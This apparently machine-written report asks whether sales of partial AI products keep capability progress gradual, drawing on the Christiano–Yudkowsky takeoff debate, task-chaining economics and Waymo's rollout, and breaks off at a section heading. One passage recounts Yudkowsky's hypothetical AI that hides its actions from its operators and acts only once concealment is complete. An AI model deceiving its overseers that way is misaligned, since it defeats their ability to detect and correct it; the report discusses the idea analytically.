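# Do profitable intermediate AI products keep capability progress in small steps?

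## The claim and what it assumes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models. To build one, a developer trains a very large neural network to predict text, and often images, sound and computer code as well, then trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and work through long tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build frontier models, because each one takes an enormous amount of computing power and skilled labour.

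A trained model is a file of numbers that few customers could use directly, so developers earn money by building products around it. They sell subscriptions to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also let other companies' software send requests to the model over the internet, and charge those companies by the amount of text processed. A third kind of product is agents, above all coding agents, which open files, write and run programs, and retry after errors, sometimes for hours before a person looks at the result. The same underlying model usually serves all of these products. A model generation is a new main model together with the smaller versions and products that the developer derives from it. An intermediate product is any AI product on sale while AI systems still fall well short of doing all human cognitive work.

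One argument about the future of AI, called the smoothing argument in this report, starts from the fact that intermediate AI products sell. If each partial advance is worth money, somebody will build and sell it before anyone builds the next one. Capability (what AI systems can do) then rises in small steps, with no large jump left to make.

Whether the claim holds matters mainly because gradual progress would give people warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long blog account of the dispute, describes the stakes. If AI improves gradually, people can see that something enormous is coming, test systems slightly weaker than human beings, and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. If it improves suddenly, most people may still think the event is thirty years away when it happens, and every safety method has to work the first time,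 without trial and error. The gradual path also has a drawback. It spreads influence over many companies and states, so nobody can steer, whereas a sudden jump gives control to whoever makes it.

Official planning relies on the same assumption. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to finish several-week software projects on their own. Such a trigger helps only if people can see AI reach that level some time before it reaches a much more dangerous one.

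### Christiano's 2018 argument

The best-known case for gradual progress is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful, and many people who worried about AI in 2018 expected a small group to get through it abruptly. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the period before powerful AI exists. Both sides expected astonishing systems eventually, but he expected weaker systems to transform the world first, while his opponents expected the world to look much as it did in 2018 until shortly before powerful AI arrived.

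His reasoning begins with the near-truism that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so the worse version comes first. He added the much more substantive claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would have almost as large an effect, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that merely very powerful AI has already transformed. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years.

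The near-truism that mediocre versions come before excellent ones establishes only their order. The gap between them could be five years or a week, and a week would be too short to help. Something has to put time between the steps, and the claim gives that role to money.

Christiano made this argument in response to a fairly technical worry. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training an extraordinary system already has enough computers to run a vast number of copies. The world could then go from no such systems to millions of them almost at once. Christiano replied that if $X buys an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have collected six months of absurd profits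 before the stronger system appeared. He also argued that a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to take what the latecomer had.

Simple arithmetic makes the condition explicit. Let P be the weaker system's profit per year, and assume, harshly, that it earns nothing once the stronger system exists. The early investor spends X/2 and takes in P/2, so the project pays only if P is greater than X. In other words, the weaker system must earn money at a yearly rate above the full price of the stronger one. That is easy to believe of an AI that really transforms the world, and much harder to believe of one that drafts emails. If P falls short, the sensible investor may wait, and the $X project may arrive with nothing just below it. (The condition relaxes if the weaker system goes on earning afterwards, or if the work that went into it makes the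 stronger system cheaper, and both seem likely in practice.)

In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano named the two hardest cases for his view. The first is nuclear weapons, the biggest historical exception to the rule that a worse version comes first and does nearly as much. He accepted this, but thought that no argument for a jump in AI was nearly as strong as those for expecting one from nuclear physics. The second is human evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of ours, but they do no science. He conceded that if the AI just short of human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use and a fast takeoff would probably follow.

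His answer was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities stayed undeveloped until small changes happened to bring them out. Developers select for usefulness directly, so an AI they built at the chimpanzee's stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee. This reply assumes that developers want useful systems at every stage, and customers are the most obvious reason they would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent, held that earlier systems may be worth little however hard developers try to make them useful. The disagreement led the two men to make competing predictions about AI revenue in 2021.

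Christiano answered the remaining proposals for how a jump could happen in the same way. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it, and that an AI businesses take a moderate time to adopt will come before one they can adopt almost instantly.

### The test of world output

Christiano also made a testable prediction that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. World output now grows roughly 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of growth around 30 percent.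 Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The test specifies the order of events, not their dates, and the name "slow takeoff", which Christiano used for his own side, has misled many readers. Growth of 19 percent a year would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman systems. Small steps can therefore come very quickly, and as the essay *Continuity Assumptions* puts it, "continuity does not imply safety". *The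 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that adjustment costs probably rise with the speed of technical change, and that rapid change might give political elites a temporary burst of power that they could use to capture institutions.

The test is not much use as a warning, because its result will be clear only once the transformation is well under way. It is better used to define what the two sides disagree about, and the evidence has to come from earlier events.

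### Four links

Christiano bases his case partly on how technologies in general have developed. The smoothing argument is narrower because it relies mainly on sales of AI products, and it makes four separate assumptions.

The claim assumes that a partial advance has value, usually on the grounds that a person can fill the gaps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a research group's catalogue of arguments for a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work), uses navigation as its example. Drivers took up computer navigation long before computers could drive, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden leap in navigation. Some abilities cannot be combined with a person's in this way. For example, a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly. If most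 of what AI offers is like this, AI will be worth little below some level of capability, called a value threshold, and a great deal above it. A threshold close to full generality, the point at which AI needs no person to fill the gaps, would break the link between profitable intermediate products and small steps.

The claim assumes that the developer can capture the value its product creates. Users may gain a great deal from a product whose maker barely covers its costs because rivals sell something similar, anyone can download a comparable model for free, or regulators bar the most lucrative uses. Competition is the most serious of these problems. Sarma and colleagues note that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between November 17 and December 11, 2025, and that each briefly claimed the top places on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. Christiano's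 early investor profits for six months, apparently with no equal on the market. A lead of a week or two is worth much less, though not all customers switch every time the rankings change.

The claim assumes that captured revenue, or the expectation of it, funds the next step before anyone can skip that step. Revenue can pay for the next model, or investors can pay for it because they expect revenue later, and a boom can run for years on expected revenue alone. A rich company, a state or a group of patient backers with funds that do not depend on products could attempt a straight shot, building very advanced AI without selling anything on the way. Steps could also be skipped if the next one turns out to be cheap because a single idea provides most of the advance, or if AI speeds up research so much that several generations of progress go by before a product could reach customers.

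There is a theoretical reason to expect investment to fill any gap that opens in value for money, but the same reasoning allows jumps in capability. AI Impacts imagines that current guns fire at 100 metres a second, and that a gun firing just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one firing just under. Manufacturers would then put effort into the faster gun until it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change, but bullet speed would jump. In this example, the pursuit of profit causes the jump in technical performance. For profitable intermediate products to keep capability progress in small steps, there would also have to be saleable guns at 200, 300 and 400 metres a second. AI Impacts calls its reasoning theoretical and does not know how well evidence supports it. The one case it offers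 is the nuclear bomb, which was a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

Finally, the claim assumes that developers release what they build. A company may hold a system back because it fears misuse, lacks the computing power to serve customers, doesn't want competitors to learn from the system, or gains more by using it for internal research than by selling it. Progress inside the company could then be gradual while everyone else sees a sudden jump. A system that is never sold also earns nothing to fund its successor, which weakens the funding link.

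If a link breaks, we lose this reason to expect small steps, but others remain. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that one advance equals. For example, a 2007 jump in the playing strength of chess programs was worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare across technology generally, and the group had verified around five. (It excludes measures that rise from zero for the first time, since every new invention produces one.) Katja Grace introduced the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), published the same day as Christiano's essay. She found none of the arguments for a jump compelling, but added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden takeoff substantial probability. A smooth record also does not prove that sales made it smooth, since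 steady growth in computing power could produce the same record without any customers.

### Three things that can be smooth or jumpy

People who argue about "smooth progress" often have different quantities in mind: the capability of the best system inside a laboratory, that of the best system outsiders can buy, or AI's effect on the economy. Any one of these can change gradually while another jumps.

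Released products can improve in larger steps than the systems in the laboratory because of when they are released. A developer that improves its best system a little each month but releases once a year gives customers twelve months of progress at once. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a real leap in the laboratory. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that outside observers relying on indirect signals would do so far less reliably.

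AI's economic effects lag behind the capabilities on sale because businesses, laws and habits change slowly. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Forecasts have changed a lot since then, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten or fifteen years, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* goes further than most, arguing that no capability threshold has special significance and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that because governments can delay products such as self-driving cars for years, useful AI may barely show up in economic statistics before a system arrives that does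 not need anyone's permission.

Economic effects can also jump while capability climbs steadily. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano's test measures only economic effect, while the smoothing argument is about capability, so neither can substitute for the other. The economic growth rate could stay flat while capability jumps inside a laboratory, and a series of modest product releases could be followed by almost any path for world output.

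Whether progress looks continuous also depends on whether it is plotted against calendar time or the effort that goes into learning. *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates this distinction with the board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose famous jump is much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort. For someone with a safety plan to finish, calendar time is what matters. A developer who increases spending tenfold in a year can stay on the effort curve and still surprise everyone tracking progress over calendar time.

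## How to judge what a partial advance is worth

In his answer to the chimpanzee example, Christiano assumes that someone will pay for an AI that is much less capable than a person. A value curve, which plots a system's monetary value at each level of capability, makes that assumption easier to examine. The smoothing argument works only if the curve starts rising well before full generality.

Nobody can draw this curve for AI as a whole, but it is fairly easy to draw for a single job. Its shape depends a great deal on how easily a person can catch the AI's mistakes and how much harm the uncaught ones do.

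### A job with ten steps

Suppose a job has ten steps, an AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the AI finishes the whole job correctly with probability p^10. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time then succeeds at the whole job only about 11 percent of the time. This is the simplest reason to think that value arrives late in AI progress.

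A person working with the system might need six minutes to check each step and an hour to do it by hand. If they catch every mistake and redo those steps, they spend 0.1 + (1 − p) hours per step on average, and save 10 × (p − 0.1) hours on a ten-hour job.

| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Jobs the AI finishes correctly alone | Hours saved out of ten with a person checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
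| 0.80 | 11% | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 8.9 |

With a checker, the saving rises linearly with p. At p = 0.80, the system finishes about one job in nine on its own, but with a checker it saves seven hours out of ten. Raising p to 0.99 saves less than two more hours. Whether most of the value comes early or late as p rises therefore depends on whether someone checks the system's work.

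Six minutes is a generous assumption, though. If checking a step takes half an hour, the saving at 0.80 falls to three hours. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the person saves nothing however good the AI gets, and only the middle column matters. So the ratio of checking time to doing time is probably the most useful number to collect about a real job. It varies greatly between kinds of work. A programmer can often run automatic tests in a few minutes, which is one reason coding agents found paying customers early. An editor who has to confirm every fact in an article may repeat most of the research.

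The calculation has also assumed that a failed job does no harm. Suppose that a failure nobody catches does damage worth D times what a good result earns. Running the AI unattended is then worthwhile only if p^10 is greater than D/(1 + D). If the damage equals the value of a good result, p has to be above about 0.933. If the damage is ten times as large, p has to be above 0.990, and if it is a hundred times as large, above 0.999. This is a value threshold because a system below it does more harm than good, so cutting its price won't make it sell. The threshold rises as mistakes do more damage, so the jobs most likely to fit the late-value story are those where mistakes are both hard to catch and very harmful.

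Two other features of the example make partial systems look worse than they usually are. One is the assumption that mistakes are independent. An AI with p = 0.80 might fail at every step of the hardest fifth of jobs and get everything right in the rest, in which case it would finish 80 percent of jobs, not 11 percent. If customers can recognise the easy jobs in advance, they can give those to the AI and do the rest themselves. But if mistakes are spread so that every job contains at least one, the AI finishes nothing. A developer's accuracy figure for single steps is a poor guide to how many jobs the AI can finish. That can only be measured by counting the whole jobs it finishes without help.

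The formula also considers only one length of job. Suppose each model generation halves the error rate per step, starting at 20 percent. Over five generations, the chance of finishing a ten-step job goes from 11 to 35, 60, 78 and 88 percent, which is a fast rise but not a sudden jump. The chance of finishing a hundred-step job stays under 1 percent for the first three generations, then reaches 8, 28 and 53 percent over the next three. Customers have jobs of every length, with different checking costs and penalties for failure, so at any time some jobs are just becoming feasible. The total market therefore grows more smoothly than the value of AI in any one job. For value to arrive all at once near full generality, most of the valuable jobs would have to become feasible together, and anyone who expects this should be able to explain what those jobs have in common.

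### Weak links

The ten-step job is a simple case of the model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which was used to explain why small differences in workers' skill can go with enormous differences in output between countries. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Ignoring machinery, a firm's expected output in the model is n × B × q₁q₂…qₙ, where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after one worker's task.

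Because the q's multiply, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. In a ten-task product, raising one q from 0.80 to 0.99 increases expected value by about 17 percentage points if the other nine are at 0.99, but by less than 3 if they are at 0.80. A system that does only one part of a job well is worth much more to a team of careful people than to a team of careless ones or a chain of other mediocre AIs. On this logic, the early buyers of partial AI should be firms whose staff were already good.

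Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't substitute two mediocre chefs for a good one. For AI this assumption is often false, because a second attempt costs very little. If the ten-step job succeeds 11 percent of the time, ten attempts produce at least one good result 68 percent of the time, provided that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons and somebody can identify a good result. Kremer's q covers both a worker who ruins one product in twenty and a worker whose every product loses a twentieth of its value. Repeated attempts help only in the first case.

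In a variant of the model, workers perform tasks in sequence and catch mistakes before wasting more effort. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. The best workers end up at the last stages because a mistake there destroys more valuable material. Unreliable AI fits naturally at the start of such a sequence, producing drafts that an expert accepts or throws away.

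Several economists have recently applied this model to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to an AI and have a worker check only the last one. Each extra step saves a check but lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds. The worker repeats the run until the result is right, so if prompting and checking one attempt takes t units of time and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected time is t divided by the product of the q's.

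One of their examples is a useful corrective to p^10. Three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and the AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If each step goes to whoever is better at it, the person does the first two, the AI does the third, and the job takes 35.4 units of human time. If the AI attempts all three and a person checks the end result, the job takes 15.6 units, less than half as much, even though the AI gets through all three only about one time in four. The example generously assumes that the worker recognises every failure, that checking three steps takes no longer than checking the last one, and that further attempts cost the firm nothing because it pays a flat subscription. If there were a serious chance of undetected failure, the result could easily reverse.

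Demirer and colleagues also show what happens as AI quality improves. In another example, one step is hard for AI and one is easy, and a person needs 14 units of time to do both. Using their formulas, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Below a quality of 0.5 the firm uses no AI at all, so improvements are worth nothing.
- From 0.5 to about 0.92 the AI does only the easy step, and human time falls slowly from 14 to 10.3 units.
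- Above 0.92 the AI does both steps with one check at the end, and human time falls quickly to 4 units at perfect quality.

So the last 8 points of quality save more time than the previous 42, and the firm abruptly reorganises its work at 0.92. Human time doesn't jump there, because the old and new arrangements take the same amount of it at the switching point, and only the rate of saving changes. The paper's claim that returns rise discontinuously is about the return to the next bit of improvement, not about total value. The value curve is flat at the start, rises slowly in the middle and is steep at the end. For the smoothing argument, this means less revenue in the middle than a straight line would give, but not all the revenue comes at the top.

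Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, get a similar result in a different way. In their model, workers have a fixed amount of time, and once a machine takes over one task, they spend more time on the remaining tasks and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may automate several at once even though the machines improve smoothly. Partial automation can even raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. This supports the idea that AI can be valuable before it can do a whole job.

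These results also undermine the most common way of estimating what AI is worth, which is to count the share of tasks in an occupation that AI can do. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such counts overstate how many workers AI will displace. Demirer and colleagues show that even the order of the tasks matters. In their example of four steps, AI does two fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the best plan uses no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI does both with a single check, and total human time falls from 28 units to about 24. They found signs of the same pattern in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, matched to lists of occupational tasks, where the steps people give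 to AI are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. One weakness is that a language model put the occupational tasks in order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

If AI does some tasks perfectly and people must do the rest, automating a fraction f of the hours in a job lets the same people complete 1/(1 − f) times as many jobs. Automating half of the hours doubles output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. This assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, where nothing substitutes for the human tasks. Economists describe milder bottlenecks with a parameter called ρ, which becomes more negative as bottlenecks get worse. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson set ρ at −0.5 in his model of AI progress, based on the economic settings he thought most similar.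 At that value, unlimited AI labour on half of a set of equal tasks would raise output about eightfold instead of twofold. In both cases, output rises much faster near full automation than at the start, but automating half of the work is still worth a great deal.

The end of the curve may also take a long time to reach. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from production improves the tasks that machines already do and lets firms automate new ones. It derives conditions under which automation stops partway and conditions under which it becomes complete. Even in the second case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks in the long run as a power of time, which is slower than any constant percentage decline. This result is purely theoretical, and AI that automates its own improvement might behave differently. But if it is right, a developer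 who can earn nothing until the last human task disappears will wait a very long time, and so has a strong reason to look for something to sell earlier.

### The car that handles 99 percent of situations

Yudkowsky's argument that value arrives late does not depend on a particular number of steps. In a written exchange about *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), his main complaint was that Christiano moved too easily from claims about technology to claims about impact. A precursor might contain 19 of the 20 ideas in a great invention and still do less than 10 percent of what the invention does. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew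 80 percent slower.

A week later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast of AI progress, joined Christiano and Yudkowsky in discussing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky thought it had few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations, and called such a car "economically almost worthless". Christiano replied that "being dumb" mattered far more than failing to cover every case.

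Yudkowsky's diagnosis implies that making a system generally smarter adds little value until it handles the last awkward cases, whereas Christiano's implies that every gain in general ability makes the system more useful in all its applications at once, even before it handles those cases. GPT-3 was a weak test because it was both incomplete and, by later standards, very dumb. Its successors are a better test. Companies now pay for coding agents that still fail at a fair share of their tasks, which supports Christiano's diagnosis, at least for software.

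The car example is stronger than it first looks, however, because the missing 1 percent can occur at any point in a trip. If a trip contains fifty situations and the car handles each with probability 0.99, it completes about 60 percent of trips. A person has to be ready to take over on all of them, since nobody knows which trip will go wrong. By the formula above, an AI that took over 99 percent of a worker's hours would multiply the worker's output by a hundred, but a car that handles 99 percent of situations frees none of the driver's hours. So the value of a system that does 99 percent of a job depends on whether the remaining 1 percent can be set aside for a person to do later or comes up without warning during the work.

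Yudkowsky himself suggested that a developer could get round the problem by building a new city, fencing it off and allowing only driverless cars on its roads. The 99 percent cars would then work and bring large economic gains. He thought this would never be allowed in the real world, given how hard it is to build anything new. Here he had moved from the value of partial technology to his argument that governments hold useful products back. Cotra answered that large gains could come from mostly unregulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. She mentioned that Google already used machine learning to share out work among its AI chips, and that programmers had started to use Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Yudkowsky thought a much better Codex could matter in many more places than the chip software could.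 He doubted that ten times as many programmers would lift world output much, but admitted he could well be wrong.

Cotra's answer has held up better. Software was lightly regulated and its results were easy to check, so a partial product could sell there long before anything comparable could in medicine or construction. That doesn't show that partial AI is valuable everywhere, but the smoothing argument only requires that it bring in enough money somewhere.

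This reply doesn't answer some of Yudkowsky's other examples, because they are not about customers. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google's DeepMind, was an impressive advance, but he argued that only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Both came from the same research programme, and DeepMind could pay for the second without selling the first. He also imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes. If it could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions, it would do nothing visible, because it would expect to get caught, but if it could hide everything, it would act. No market puts a price on the partial ability to hide.

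Christiano's response to the Wright Flyer was that the aeroplane had to get much better before it was important, and that aviation came to resemble an ordinary industry as that happened. Inventions usually start small for this reason and grow through years of investment. This seems right about aeroplanes. Flight is a sharp threshold in what a machine can do, but the first aeroplane to cross it carried one person a short distance and was worth very little. An invention can cross a threshold in function long before it crosses one in value, and an industry can grow gradually in between.

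*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of the argument for sudden jumps in capability that sales figures can't refute. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if each produces slightly more, and a little more uranium is enough to make the difference. A similar threshold may have separated people from chimpanzees, and AI might cross one by gaining a single missing ability, perhaps long-term memory or continual learning. According to the supplement, nobody knows where such thresholds lie or how close current systems are. Systems below a threshold could therefore sell well, and capability could still jump when the threshold was crossed. But no amount of smooth progress would count against the argument either,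 until AI had already passed human level. The argument is a reason to be uncertain about the future, but it doesn't give much guidance on the value of the systems on sale now.

AI Impacts discusses the related idea that a system can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be far better than the person at some parts. By the time driverless cars are safe enough for all conditions, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common. The group responds with its navigation example, in which drivers had the computer's help long before computers could drive. It also doubts that value must jump when AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better, because people differ in skill and how they compare with AI varies by task. Even when AI is compared with one particular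 person, AI Impacts expects no threshold unless the employer has to choose one or the other.

This last condition is worth checking for any job. A law firm can give the first draft to an AI and the argument in court to a lawyer. But either the AI or the driver has to be in charge of a moving car, and handing control back and forth at speed turned out to be the hardest part of building a partly automated car.

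### When customers cannot keep up

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different reason to expect value to arrive late. He thought intermediate models could be very valuable in principle, but that companies would first have to do a lot of tedious work to connect the models to their data, build software around their weaknesses and change how people work. He expected developers to reach a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new employee does, uses the same computer, documents and messages, and needs hardly any of that preparation. It could easily arrive before most companies had finished fitting the earlier models into their work, in which case the economic value of AI would jump.

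The jump he describes is in economic effect, so it weakens the smoothing argument only if it changes how developers fund new models. If customers get little out of intermediate models because they are still installing each one when the next arrives, they won't pay enough to fund the next model, and developers will have to rely on investors who are waiting for the drop-in worker.

How much frequent releases discourage adoption depends on whether the work of preparing for one model carries over to the next. Suppose a company spends $2 million fitting a model into its work and saves $1 million a year, so it breaks even after two years. If a better model appears every six months and makes the earlier preparation useless, it makes sense to wait, and a company that keeps reasoning this way never buys anything. If the better model works with the same connections, the company keeps its investment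 and saves more, so frequent releases make early adoption more attractive.

Probably only some of the preparation survives a change of model. A company that has connected its databases and set up a way to test results can often replace the model behind them easily. Software written to work around an old model's weaknesses becomes useless, and the way the company organised the work may too. In the two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, a firm that hired and trained people to do the hard step by hand would have to undo this at a quality of 0.92. To judge Aschenbrenner's argument for a given product, it would help to know how many months a typical customer takes to get from purchase to regular use, and how much of the setup work the customer repeats when the next model comes out.

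Products also differ in how much preparation they need. A coding agent works with files and tests the programmer already has, so a programmer can start using it the same day. A system that approves insurance claims has to fit into old databases, legal duties and the jobs of several departments. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much more convincing for insurance claims than for code. Better models may also do some of the preparation themselves, which would shorten the delay his argument depends on.

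### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Driving is a good test case because companies have built both partial and complete products. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and keeps its distance while a licensed driver watches the road and stays responsible. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. Carmakers have sold driver assistance in many millions of cars, which suggests that Yudkowsky's 99 percent car has some value. Tesla alone had put its Autopilot system into about two million cars in the United States by December 2023.

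That number is public because Tesla had to recall the cars, using a software update, after regulators concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Google had run into the same problem about ten years earlier. Its self-driving project, which began in 2009 and later became Waymo, had developed a system for motorways and lent it to employees. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told Reuters in 2017 that cameras in the cars had recorded them napping, putting on makeup and playing with their phones at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. They had lost track of their surroundings, so they could not have taken over safely. Google dropped the system and worked on cars that would never need a driver's help.

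The ten-step arithmetic explains why this was reasonable. Watching a car drive takes as long as driving it, so the owner of a partly automatic car gains comfort and perhaps safety but no time. A taxi company gains even less, because it still has to pay the driver. But the arithmetic leaves out that the checker gets worse as the system gets better. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 percent of them, one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the car improves to one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver, after weeks with nothing to do, catches only 80 percent, one gets through every 50,000 miles, and the better system is twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented, but a drop this large in the driver's attention is plausible. Between assistance and full automation, a system's value can therefore fall, not just stay flat, so a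 developer may have good reason to skip the stages in between. A few AI developers have likewise chosen to skip intermediate products.

The choice left Waymo with little to sell for a long time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work out of its other businesses, and outside investors did not put money in until March 2020. That October, eleven years after the project began, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. It reached the complete product before Tesla, which had earned money from driver assistance throughout. Tesla started carrying paying passengers in its own robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car to monitor it.

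But the complete product also arrived in stages. Waymo opened one area at a time, starting with wide, dry suburban streets, and went on to San Francisco and Los Angeles. It did not offer public rides on freeways until November 2025. It reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. A year later, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By the end of October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next.

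Waymo opens even a single city in stages. In September 2026, it was gradually letting people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa use the service, after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later it opened San Diego and Tampa to anybody with the app, along with San Antonio, where it also began serving the airport (Waymo 2026). At the end of October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within one week in and around Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Fleet sizes also vary widely. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

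Waymo could grow this way because its threshold applies to each place separately. A car that fails in 1 percent of situations across a whole country may handle nearly all of those on a chosen set of streets, in weather the company accepts. Waymo runs its cars only on those streets. This is close to Yudkowsky's fenced city, except that Waymo didn't need to build a fence or a new city, and its cars share the road with human drivers. The partial system became a complete product within a small area, and Waymo expanded the area as the system improved.

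Companies can divide other kinds of work in the same way if they can tell in advance which cases are easy. They can let an AI handle refunds below a certain amount, or routine questions in one language, and send the rest to people. This is harder when easy and difficult cases look alike at the start, as they often do in research or medical diagnosis. The approach would not apply to the systems Yudkowsky worries about most, which would not stay within limits that others set.

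Getting past the safety threshold did not make the taxis profitable. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, but the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately. It includes them in Other Bets, a division that also holds other businesses and has lost money every year since Alphabet began reporting it. Hong reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier.

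Investors have paid for the expansion regardless. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and took out its first loan, of $5 billion, in October. Seventeen years after the project began, fares have covered only a small part of its cost. The service has nevertheless grown in small steps, because the technology and the company's caution prevented faster growth. Progress in driving has therefore been gradual even though sales at one stage did not pay for the next.

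## How to read what successive models and products have earned

Fares have paid for little of Waymo's development, but language models have sold far better. Anthropic got its first paying customers in 2023 and took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sales on this scale are strong evidence that people will pay for AI that still falls well short of full generality. They also allow a harder test of whether each better model brings its developer more money than the one before. That test requires sorting the figures first, because companies and journalists quote several kinds of revenue as though they were the same.

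### Run-rate and recognised revenue

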